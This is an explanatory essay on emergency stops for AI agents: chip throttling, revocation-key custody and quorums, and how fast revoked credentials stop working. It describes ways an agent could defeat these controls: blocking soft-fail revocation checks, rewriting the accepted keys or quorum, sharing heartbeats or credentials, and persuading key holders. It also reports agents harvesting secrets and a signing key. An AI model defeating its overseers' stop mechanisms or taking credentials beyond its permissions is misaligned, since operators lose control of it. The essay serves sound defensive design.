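A chip serving a model often handles requests from many users at once. If the authorities disabled it to stop one invoice agent, they would interrupt everyone else using it. The agent's harness would keep running and might get its next step from another chip.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing the chip down instead. The researchers restricted parts of the memory system in simulations of NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared store of data, to an eighth of its size cut the speed at which a model processed its prompt by about 80%. Adding delay to the cache cut the speed at which the model wrote its answer by a similar amount. Both changes affected six ordinary GPU programs much less, whereas disabling some of the chip's cores slowed almost everything. After a change, the chip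 settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, or 5 to 80 microseconds at 1 GHz.

This protects a physics simulation from a measure aimed at a language model, but it doesn't protect one language model's users from a measure aimed at another model. The whole chip shares the L2 cache, so every agent relying on it would slow down. At a fifth of its normal speed, the invoice agent would still pay the fraudster, but the delay could give responders time to investigate if the order to slow down reached the chip. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model or an attacker might try to block an order from outside the chip.

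Petrie and colleagues suggest a list of computing tasks that chips would run even without a licence. The list could include small jobs, common simulations and approved models with particular safeguards. This would protect innocent users and limit the authoriser's power, but it could also exempt most agents. If the list included the model that the invoice agent uses, refusing to renew the licence wouldn't stop the agent.

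### NVIDIA's objection and the Chip Security Act

On August 5, 2025, NVIDIA published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Reber wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read private communications and turned out to have security flaws.

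The comparison is only partly fair. A kill switch doesn't have to reveal anybody's data, and someone who stole a licensing key could keep chips running but couldn't use the key to turn them off. Reber's warning about a single point of failure is stronger, because if an authoriser lost its key or refused to issue licences, every chip that depended on it would eventually halt. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers are unlikely to want chips that the US government can disable. But Petrie points out that chipmakers have an incentive to support licensing, because governments might allow them to sell licensed chips to customers who couldn't otherwise buy them.

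Reber accepted controls that customers choose, such as software for wiping a lost phone. Sentry, which NVIDIA announced a year later, fits that position because the data centre's owner sets its rules.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the US Chip Security Act, a separate bill from the AI Kill Switch Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that had been diverted. It would not require a function that disables a chip. But it would direct the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and Congress often rewrites bills before passing them.

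Verifying a chip's location is technically close to controlling the chip. In one method that Petrie and colleagues describe, the chip contacts a trusted computer and estimates its distance from that computer by how long the reply takes. If the firmware also makes the chip stop when it can't confirm its location, whoever runs the trusted computer can switch the chip off by not replying.

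## Who should hold the keys?

A chip, gateway or network card that carries out signed orders will do so for anyone who has the signing key. A revocation key is the secret cryptographic key whose signature makes a stop order valid. Key custody covers who holds that key, where they store it and who must agree to its use. Poor custody can leave an operator unable to order a stop, or let an outsider order one. Extra copies of the key guard against loss but increase the risk of theft.

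### The candidates

Several parties could hold a key to the same agent. The table gives general judgements, and particular companies and regulators will differ.

| Holder | What it can see | How fast it can act | How it could abuse or lose the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company using the agent | Which agents it runs, what they are for and what a stop would cost | Minutes, if somebody is on call | It may put off an expensive stop, or keep the key where its agents can reach it |
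| Model's developer | Requests to the models it serves, but not everything the agents' tools do | Minutes, but only for copies it serves | It could cut off a customer in a dispute, and one theft could affect every customer |
| Cloud provider | Machines, accounts and network traffic, but rarely an agent's purpose | Minutes | It could stop unrelated work or act on a forged request |
| Chip maker | Very little after the sale | Slowly, unless the chips regularly contact it | One stolen key might control chips in many countries |
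| Regulator | Mainly what companies report | Probably hours or days | It could give in to political pressure, and foreign spies would want the key |
| Several jointly | Whatever the members tell one another | As long as it takes to reach enough of them | Members could collude, or all be out of contact at once |

The company using the agents is the best default holder of the keys, because it knows which agents can safely be shut down. *Law at the Speed of AI* also starts with the user, by analogy with the common-law rule that whoever appointed an agent can end its authority. But a company that depends on its agents has a reason to hesitate before shutting them down.

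A developer can compare traffic from many customers, so it may notice an attack before any of them does. But it can also miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in ten monitoring trials at Anthropic, half of 40 specially designed simulated attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time.

IT Brew points out that when a company buys software with a built-in agent, both the vendor and the company's chief information officer have a claim to the kill switch. They could hold separate keys for different kinds of shutdown. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. A company could let one person stop an agent but require several people to halt the whole account.

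The case for giving a regulator the keys is strongest when a company doesn't want to stop its agents. Barnett and colleagues argue that authorities may need to shut down a data centre quickly if it is running a rogue AI or a large cyberattack. But a government that can order a shutdown doesn't need to hold the keys. Perez would have the law require whoever controls each point where an agent can be stopped to maintain the means of stopping it, and to use them when ordered. The keys then stay with people who know what else a shutdown would stop, and no single office holds the keys to every company's agents. If a company refuses, the regulator can order the company's cloud provider to stop the agent.

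A chip maker has the weakest claim, because it knows least about the agents and its key would affect the most people.

### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that creates keys, stores them and signs with them internally. Software sends it a message and receives a signature, but never the key. In July, OpenAI's agents found the material for Artifactory's signing key in Artifactory's storage. If the key had been kept in a working HSM, they couldn't have copied it.

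An agent might be able to use a signing key even if the key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM typically signs for any program that logs in with the right credentials, so an agent that controls the connected server can keep requesting signatures. An HSM that signs stop orders therefore needs a condition that the server can't meet by itself, such as several people inserting smartcards.

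### How several people sign one order

A quorum is the number of key holders, m out of n, who must agree before an order is valid. The simplest way to enforce one is to give each holder a separate key and have the device count the signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a system like this for controlling an agent's halts, with three registered holders. The system rejected orders with too few signatures. It also rejected all 1,000 orders in which an attacker had one holder's key and forged another's signature, and all 1,000 that counted one key twice. Any such system should pass these tests, but an attacker with two real keys would still satisfy a quorum of two.

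If each holder has a separate key, every device needs an up-to-date list of holders. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, instead splits a single key among the holders. Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through any one point. So for a quorum of two, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

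Suppose the key is 7 and the arithmetic works like a clock with the hours 0 to 10, so that 11 becomes 0. The line 7 + 3x, with x running from 1 to 5, gives five holders the shares 10, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Three hours after 10 is 2 on this clock, so holders 1 and 2 can together work out that the line rises by 3 at each step. They then subtract 3 from 10 to get the key, 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some line through that one point. Real keys are numbers with more than 70 digits.

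To sign this way, the holders have to bring their shares together, and the machine they use briefly has the whole key. An agent in control of that machine could copy it. A threshold signature avoids this by having each holder sign with a share:

1. The holders generate the key jointly, so that each receives a share and nobody ever has the whole key. IPTF, a group in the Ethereum blockchain project, recommends this for institutions.
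2. A responder sends the holders a stop order.
3. Each holder who agrees picks a secret random number and sends out a value that commits to it without revealing it.
4. Each of them combines the random number, the share and the order into a partial signature.
5. A coordinator adds the partial signatures together, and the device checks the result with one public key.

The addition works because the key is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's. Here that is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 on the clock. Suppose the holders pick the random numbers 3 and 5, and scrambling turns the order into the number 4. Holder 1 sends 3 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 83, or 6 on the clock. Holder 2 sends 5 − 4 × 2 = −3, or 8. The sum is 14, or 3. Someone with the whole key would get (3 + 5) + 4 × 7 = 36, which is also 3. The coordinator sees only the 6 and the 8, and can't work out the shares because the random numbers hide them.

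*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a full version of the protocol that takes two rounds of messages and has extra protection against forgery. An earlier draft, *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Connolly, 2022), makes the signature compatible with a common standard, so a device can check it without special software. But the signature doesn't show who signed, so the company has to record that separately.

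Official standards are less advanced. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designs in January, and NIST, the US standards agency, was still holding preview talks about them in October.

### The quorum calculation

Suppose the company with 2,000 agents gives shares of its revocation key to five people. In an emergency, each has a 10% chance of being unavailable. Over a year, each has a 1% chance of coming under an attacker's control. If these events are all independent and the quorum is two, a stop fails when nobody is available or only one person is:

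0.1^5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.00046, or about 0.05%

A malicious stop requires the attacker to control at least two holders:

1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 = 0.00098, or about 0.1%

The last two columns of the table also include shared causes of failure, with an assumed 1% chance that one event makes all five holders unavailable and an assumed 0.1% chance that one attack captures all five.

| Quorum | Stop fails | Malicious stop | Stop fails, with a shared cause | Malicious stop, with a shared cause |
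|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.001% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A quorum of two looks like the best choice for the invoice agents. It makes a malicious stop about fifty times less likely than a quorum of one, and a legitimate stop still fails only about once in 2,000 emergencies if the holders are independent. The risk of a malicious stop is measured per year and the risk of a failed stop per emergency, so a company that expects many emergencies should give more weight to failed stops.

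The 10% chance that a holder can't be reached also depends on how long the company can wait. If each holder had a 30% chance of not answering within five minutes at night, a quorum of two would fail 3.1% of the time and a quorum of three 16%.

Shared causes can make both risks much higher. All five people may use the same phone network, log in through the same company account or be at the same conference. A flaw in one model of HSM could expose every share. With the shared causes in the table, a quorum of three is about 100 times more vulnerable to a malicious stop than in the independent calculation.

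In April 2026, thieves stole about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange controlled by a quorum of two out of five key holders. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), North Korean operatives had spent months posing as a trading firm, meeting Drift's staff at conferences and depositing more than $1 million of their own money. They used this one deception to trick two key holders into signing transactions that handed over control of the exchange, then took the money within minutes.

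The signatures also had no expiry date, whereas an ordinary transaction on the same blockchain expires after about 90 seconds. Stop and restart orders should therefore expire, and each holder should read the full order on a device that the requester doesn't control. The law firm Crowell & Moring recommends a quorum of more than half the holders and a delay of one to three days before major actions. A delay makes sense before restarting a fleet but would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop.

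### Fewer people to stop than to restart

OpenAI didn't stop its agents on June 27, when it should have, and restarted them on July 7 before it understood what they had done. Both mistakes support requiring fewer people to order a stop than to approve a restart. The company can do this with two keys, a stop key that needs two of the five holders and a restart key that needs three. Each device would accept the stop key only for stop orders and the restart key only for restart orders.

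If a restart required four of the five holders, an attacker who controlled two could stop the fleet and veto every attempt to restart it. With a quorum of three, the other three holders can still restart it. They should replace the stop key first, or the attacker will stop the fleet again.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) builds a similar asymmetry into a mathematical model. People affected by an agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. The model adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who contribute 4 each count as 100, while one objector who contributes 36 counts as 36.

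An agent needs a bigger lead in the vote to start than to continue. If starting required a lead of 50 and continuing required 30, a running agent with a lead of 40 could continue, but a stopped one couldn't start. An agent that wins the vote receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing.

A vote like this would be too slow in an emergency, and Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. They consider the main unsolved problem to be that the agent could manipulate the voters. Key holders face the same risk, and an agent trying to get itself restarted would need to persuade only three people.

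The asymmetric rule assumes that a stopped agent does less harm than a running one. That is usually true of an agent that pays invoices but may not be true of one that dispatches ambulances. The company could raise the stop quorum for the ambulance agent to three, but then too few holders would be available in about one emergency in 117, even if their availability were independent. It would probably do better to let one holder take a milder step, such as blocking the agent's newest permission, and require three for a full stop. It would also need people ready to take over the dispatching.

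### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether an answer is genuine. Those signatures depend on one key at the top, the root zone key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for this key and manages it through a function called IANA.

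IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) keeps the key in HSMs at secure facilities. Using it requires three of seven outside officers, none of whom may be affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. At a ceremony, each officer's smartcard or other credential goes into the HSM in turn, and enough officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active. The policy publishes the smartcards' PIN, 11223344, so the protection must come from the cards, the locked boxes that hold them and the people watching.

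Recovering the backup takes a larger quorum. Seven people hold shares of the key that protects it, and five must take part. No person or organisation may ever hold the whole key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film themselves drilling open the officers' safe deposit boxes if the officers can't attend before the current signatures expire. The quorum therefore makes secret use of the key very difficult, but it doesn't prevent the operator from using it openly in an emergency. A company could set up a similar emergency procedure for its revocation key, provided that using it always leaves evidence.

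The comparison fails on speed. IANA's policy requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, which is far too slow to stop an agent. This delay is acceptable for the root because officers approve signatures in advance, so address lookups don't have to wait for them.

A company could borrow that idea by having its key holders sign a few stop orders in advance and locking the orders away for on-call staff to use. Somebody who stole one could stop the fleet but not restart it. Given what happened at Drift, each order should at least have a serial number and an expiry date.

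### The locks on American nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States was placing nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including those of its allies. The National Security Archive records fears of "an Ally seizing a weapon" or a psychotic person firing one. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for all of these weapons in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*.

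The order came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

- protecting a weapon from one psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

The best lock then available kept a bomb or missile warhead from working until somebody entered a preset number. Headquarters at any level could hold the number. In a crisis, headquarters could also give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before the lock was fitted, but would also bring back the earlier risk. Similarly, a company that lowers its restart quorum during a long outage makes restarting easier but accepts more risk.

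Wiesner wrote that the locks couldn't fully achieve the last aim without more work on making a weapon destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass its lock. A signature check has a similar weakness, because an agent that controls the device that runs it can remove the check.

A permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is a better precedent for restarting agents than for stopping them. It blocks the weapon's use until someone enters the code, but it can't recall the weapon after launch. Keeping a weapon locked also interrupts no useful work, whereas stopping the company's agents does, because they work all day. Anyone who learns the weapon's code can reuse it, but a signature on one restart order can't authorise another.

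### Keeping keys beyond an agent's reach

An agent with administrator rights can read most of what its machine stores, and OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from one central store. So the company should keep the shares of its revocation key out of the password store, backups and cloud accounts that its agents use. The people who hold the shares should also sign on devices that don't run agents and that the company's ordinary administrator accounts can't manage.

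Protecting the shares isn't enough if an agent can change the settings of the device that checks signatures. It could replace the public key with its own, or raise the quorum from two to six when there are only five holders. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that an agent doesn't need intent to defeat a kill switch, only a goal that shutdown would obstruct. Changing the accepted keys or the quorum should require approval from at least as many holders as a restart does.

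The same techniques can protect the keys an agent uses for its own work. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a move away from keeping signing keys in the software that runs the agent, towards alternatives such as isolating the key in hardware, splitting it among several parties, or using accounts with built-in spending limits. If the bank accepted signed payment orders, the company could give the invoice agent one share of the signing key and keep another in a gateway. The agent could then not pay anyone without the gateway, which could stop new payments by refusing to sign.

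### Replacing keys and holders

The root key's history suggests that changing a key takes longer than planned. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), ICANN and Verisign postponed the first change from October 2017 to October 2018 because some computers seemed to lack the new key. They planned to change it every three years after that, but the pandemic disrupted the key ceremonies. They then had to retire a key made in 2023 because the manufacturer of its HSMs was about to end support.

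The next change came on October 11, 2026, 21 months after ICANN first published the new key. Both keys remain valid during the transition so that operators have time to update their systems (ICANN, 2026). JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports that the change went to plan, though some systems were affected and ICANN was looking into them. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

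A company should also install its new public key everywhere before using it. An outdated key on a DNS server gets noticed because users can't reach websites, but a gateway with an outdated revocation key seems to work normally until it rejects a stop order. After each key change, the company therefore needs to test that every device accepts an order signed with the new key.

If somebody steals the key, the company can't wait 21 months. It can prepare by installing the public half of a spare key on every device and giving shares of the private half to different people.

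A kill switch should never need every key holder, because losing one should be routine. Even experts in cryptography lose keys. Schneier (2025) recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three trustees' keys to count the votes in its 2025 online election. One trustee lost his, so the association had to annul the election and run it again, this time with a quorum of two out of three.

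When a holder leaves, the others can issue new shares of the same key. In the earlier example, they could replace the line 7 + 3x with 7 + 5x, which still crosses the axis at 7. The shares become 1, 6, 0, 5 and 10, and an old share combined with a new one gives the wrong key. Devices need no update, because the public key hasn't changed. But two former holders who kept their old shares could still recover the key, so the company should replace the key itself if it doesn't trust the people who left.

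### Rehearsal

IANA's policy requires everyone who holds a share of the root's backup key to prove once a year that they still have it. Holders who authorize a stop need to practice more often, because they must also answer quickly. The company could call its five holders without warning at night and on weekends, record how long it takes to get two signatures, and replace the assumed 10% in its calculation with the measured figure.

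The test order should use the real revocation key and pass through the real devices, but apply only to a few agents set aside for testing. If staff practise with a separate test key, they won't discover that a gateway has the wrong revocation key. Some exercises should make a key holder, the company's chat system or its usual login service unavailable, since the calculation that assumes independence leaves out these shared causes of failure. Others should send orders that are expired, forged or one signature short, to check that every device refuses them.

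Restarting also needs practice. Before signing, the three key holders should have to explain what the agents did, which routes the company has closed, and how it knows they are closed.

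## How long does a revocation take to reach every agent?

Once two key holders have signed a stop order, the company can revoke an agent's permissions almost immediately at the issuer, the system that hands out its credentials. But the agent uses those credentials at banks, databases and email services, and some of these will accept them until the revocation reaches them. Permission that still works in this way is called stale authority. An agent that makes five tool calls a second can use it for up to 300 calls a minute.

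### Four ways to deliver a revocation

A revocation can reach a service such as the invoice agent's bank in four ways.

| Channel | How it works | Longest delay | If the link to the issuer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | The service regularly downloads a list of revoked credentials | The time between downloads | The service relies on an old list or refuses everyone |
| Check at each use | The service asks the issuer about the credential before every action | About one round trip | The service lets the action through or refuses it |
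| Pushed event | The issuer sends the service a message | The delivery time | The message doesn't arrive |
| Expiring lease | The credential ends by itself unless the issuer renews it | Whatever remains of the lease | The credential still ends on time |

A credential's time to live (TTL) is how long it stays valid after the issuer creates it. The chip licences described earlier also expire unless renewed, though they last for days. A company can combine expiry with revocation messages pushed to each service. The message usually stops the agent within seconds, and any service that missed it will stop accepting the credential when the TTL ends.

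### Web certificates

Websites have had this problem since the 1990s. A web certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website and not an impostor's. If a thief steals the secret key that goes with the certificate, the issuer has to revoke the certificate, and the revocation has to reach browsers all over the world.

Issuers began by publishing lists of revoked certificates, which could grow quickly. In 2014 a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed secret keys on many web servers, and the mass revocations that followed increased one issuer's list from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes.

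The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser ask the issuer about a single certificate instead. This gave issuers a record of which sites people visited. Browser makers also had to decide what to do when no answer came. If browsers had refused to connect, an outage at one issuer could have made every site that used it unreachable. People would also have had trouble with hotel and airport Wi-Fi, where the browser has to load a login page before it can reach an issuer. Most browsers therefore accepted a certificate when the check got no answer, a policy known as soft-fail.

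An attacker with a stolen certificate usually controls part of the network between the victim and the website, and can block the revocation check too. In 2012, Google engineer Adam Langley compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome dropped most of these checks that year and began receiving a short list of important revocations from Google. In 2025, Firefox adopted CRLite, which compresses a nearly complete list of revocations into a file small enough to send to every browser.

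Issuers also shortened certificate lifetimes, because a certificate expires even when an attacker blocks every message. The maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 39 months in 2015 to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its OCSP service in 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days.

Like the thief, an agent that has taken over its server may be able to block any check that passes through that server. If a gateway soft-fails, blocking the check is enough to defeat the kill switch. Expiry helps as well, but lifetimes have to be far shorter than on the web, because an agent making five calls a second makes about 2.6 million in six days.

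### OAuth tokens and pushed events

Many agents get their permissions through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. The agent receives an access token and presents it with each request. OAuth lets a token be revoked, but the revocation goes only to the server that issued the token. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security consultancy ERNW, explains that the effect then depends on the token.

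An opaque token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the service receiving it has to ask the issuer what it permits, and learns then if it has been revoked. A self-contained token lists its own permissions and expiry time and carries the issuer's signature. The service checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so it accepts a revoked token until the token expires.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, uses self-contained tokens. It doesn't support OAuth's revocation standard or the standard that lets services check a token's status, which Microsoft considers too much overhead because it adds a round trip to every call. Tokens already issued can therefore keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes a user's sessions, enough time for an agent making five calls a second to take up to 27,000 actions.

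Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes, but found that this made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks", so it turned to pushed events instead. The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for messages between an issuer and the services that accept its tokens. When an administrator disables an account, for example, the issuer can notify the services, which can then refuse that account's tokens before they expire. ERNW measured how long Microsoft's version takes.

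| Event | Delay in Microsoft's documentation | Delay in ERNW's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams, up to 5 minutes for Exchange |
| Microsoft's software rates a user as high-risk | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Request comes from a forbidden network location | None | None |
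| Administrator changes a group's members or an access policy | Up to a day | Not tested |

ERNW ran each test only three times, so its figures are rough. Location rules take effect immediately because the service already has a copy of the rule and can check each request's address against it. Group changes can take longer than responders expect. If an operator removes the invoice agent from the "may pay suppliers" group, the change may not take effect until the next day, whereas revoking the agent's sessions usually takes minutes.

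Pushed events also reach only some services. ERNW examined tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and other resources, and only 33 supported pushed events. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, did not. The program that requests a token also chooses whether the token will respond to pushed events, so a thief who has stolen the means to request tokens can ask for one that won't.

Microsoft lets tokens that respond to pushed events last up to 28 hours because it expects the events to cut off access in an emergency. ERNW found this longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 resources, but if an event fails to reach one of them, an agent could make 504,000 calls before its token expires. ERNW recommends a setting that returns the lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes.

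Support is narrower still for agents that run under their own identity instead of a person's. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, pushed events apply only to requests for Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, and don't cover managed identities, which Azure creates for programs that run there. Deleting an application's identity may not end its access immediately. In michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a tester deleted one and could still make requests for up to 24 hours after the token's creation. This was one person's undated test, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem since. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a newer command that marks an application as compromised and pushes out the revocation.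 The administrator needs a separate policy to prevent people from signing in to the application again.

Undoing a mistaken stop also takes time. Microsoft says that if an administrator disables an account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that the account is enabled, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

### How many actions get through

The number of actions an agent can take under stale authority is at most:

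action rate × (TTL + propagation delay)

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a paper mainly about which agents should lose authority when one delegation ends, suggest this limit without proving it. It follows from the worst case:

1. The company revokes the invoice agent's permission.
2. The news takes 10 seconds to reach the server that renews credentials. This is the propagation delay.
3. Just before the news arrives, the server renews the agent's credential for another full TTL.
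4. The agent can act until that credential expires, so its last action comes at most one TTL plus 10 seconds after the company's decision.

With a TTL of 300 seconds, an agent that makes five calls a second can take 5 × (300 + 10) = 1,550 actions. With a TTL of 10 seconds, it can take 5 × (10 + 10) = 100. The shorter TTL requires more renewals. If each of the company's 2,000 agents renews once per TTL, the server handles about 7 renewals a second (2,000 ÷ 300) with the longer TTL and 200 a second with the shorter one.

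| TTL | Most stale actions per agent | Most stale actions by 2,000 agents | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 1,550 | 3.1 million | 7 |
| 60 seconds | 350 | 700,000 | 33 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 200,000 | 200 |

Shortening the TTL below 10 seconds doesn't help much. Half of the remaining 100 actions come from the propagation delay, so the company would do better to speed up its messages.

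An ordinary server can easily handle 200 small requests a second. The bigger problem with a short TTL is that the agents depend more heavily on the renewal server. If that server is down for 30 seconds during a restart, all 2,000 agents will stop if their TTL is 10 seconds. With a TTL of 300 seconds, none will stop, provided they renew halfway through each TTL. This is probably part of what Microsoft found when it shortened its token lifetimes.

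The formula works only if services check the expiry time at every action, and some don't. It also fails if sub-agents get a fresh TTL. Suppose the invoice agent delegates a job one second before its own credential expires, and the issuer gives the sub-agent a full 300 seconds. The sub-agent can then act for almost 610 seconds after the revocation, long enough for about 3,050 actions, and each further level of delegation adds 300 seconds. To prevent this, the issuer should never let a sub-agent's credential outlast its parent's. Even then, as Zhu and Wang point out, an agent may have used its token to set up a job that never checks the token again.

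The length of a lease also depends on when the machine starts counting. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes leases for agents on supercomputers, where each machine regularly sends a signed heartbeat, a short message reporting its status. The machine counts its lease from when it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin. Suppose a heartbeat leaves at 2:05:00 and approval for a 30-second lease comes back at 2:05:04. With a two-second margin, the lease ends at 2:05:28. If the machine counted from when the approval arrived, a slow network would extend the lease. An agent that controls the machine might ignore the clock, so the services the agent uses should also enforce the expiry time.

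### Heartbeats from parent to child

When a company shuts down an agent that has delegated work, the sub-agents may carry on until their own credentials expire. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that a sub-agent's permission should lapse when its parent stops proving that it is alive. With the recommended settings, the system works like this:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current 10-second slot, and sends it to its sub-agents.
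2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The service, which already has the parent's public key, checks both signatures and confirms that the sub-agent belongs to that parent.
4. The service compares the slot number with its own clock, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three slots old.

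Once a parent agent's heartbeats stop, every service refuses the parent's sub-agents and any sub-agents below them, so the operator doesn't need to find them or send them anything. The services don't need to contact a central server, so the stop works even when the network is down.

Deochake proves that the longest a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. Suppose slot 100 begins at 2:05:00, and the operator stops the parent just after it sends that slot's heartbeat. The service accepts the heartbeat until slot 103 ends at 2:05:40, which is the 30-second maximum age plus the 10-second interval. A service whose clock runs one second slow would accept it for 41 seconds. At five calls a second, each sub-agent could take about 200 more actions.

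In testing, the longest delay with these settings was 39.2 seconds. In another test with shorter intervals, a sub-agent two levels down kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit, which may be a small timing error. Deochake also tried the system on five working agents that used GPT-4o-mini. After the parent's shutdown, the agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. When an agent was instructed to ignore authentication errors, it kept trying, but the services refused all 10 attempts. The result should also hold for models newer than GPT-4o-mini because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

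Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing 40 seconds with a token's one-hour lifetime. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold, and an ordinary 30-second lease would do about as well. The real advantages are that services can check heartbeats offline and that one stop covers every descendant.

Anyone who copies the parent's signing key can keep the heartbeats going, and the operator then has to send every service a new key. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware, but an agent that controls the parent's machine might still be able to request signatures, as with a hardware security module. The operator should therefore run the heartbeat from somewhere the parent can't control.

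Stopping one sub-agent is also less certain than stopping all of them. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to the unwanted sub-agent. But the others all receive the same heartbeat, so one of them could pass on a copy, and the service would accept it. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials with one another in July, so operators should expect sub-agents to share heartbeats too.

Lost heartbeats can stop agents that nobody has revoked. In a simulation where the network dropped 10% of heartbeats, services refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because they cut off an agent only after it missed several heartbeats in a row. A complete loss of contact freezes every sub-agent after about 40 seconds, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. To prevent this, the parent could send heartbeats in advance, but three spare heartbeats would let a revoked sub-agent keep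 working for another 30 seconds.

### Counting actions instead of seconds

Under a lease of fixed length, a fast agent can take more actions after its permission is revoked than a slow one can. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of actions instead. Each credential works for a set number of uses, say 50. The agent then has to request a new one, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's permission. A revoked agent can therefore take at most 50 more actions with that credential, however fast it works.

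Parakhin compared this with three other methods in a simulation that measured time in ticks. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions over ten runs. In the first scenario, one agent synchronised sales records at 100 actions per tick. In the second, the company revoked a chain of payment agents. In the third, an agent began behaving abnormally, and the system revoked its permission automatically.

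| Method | Fast sales agent | Payment agents | Abnormal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed event | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Periodic check | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiring lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Limit on actions | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

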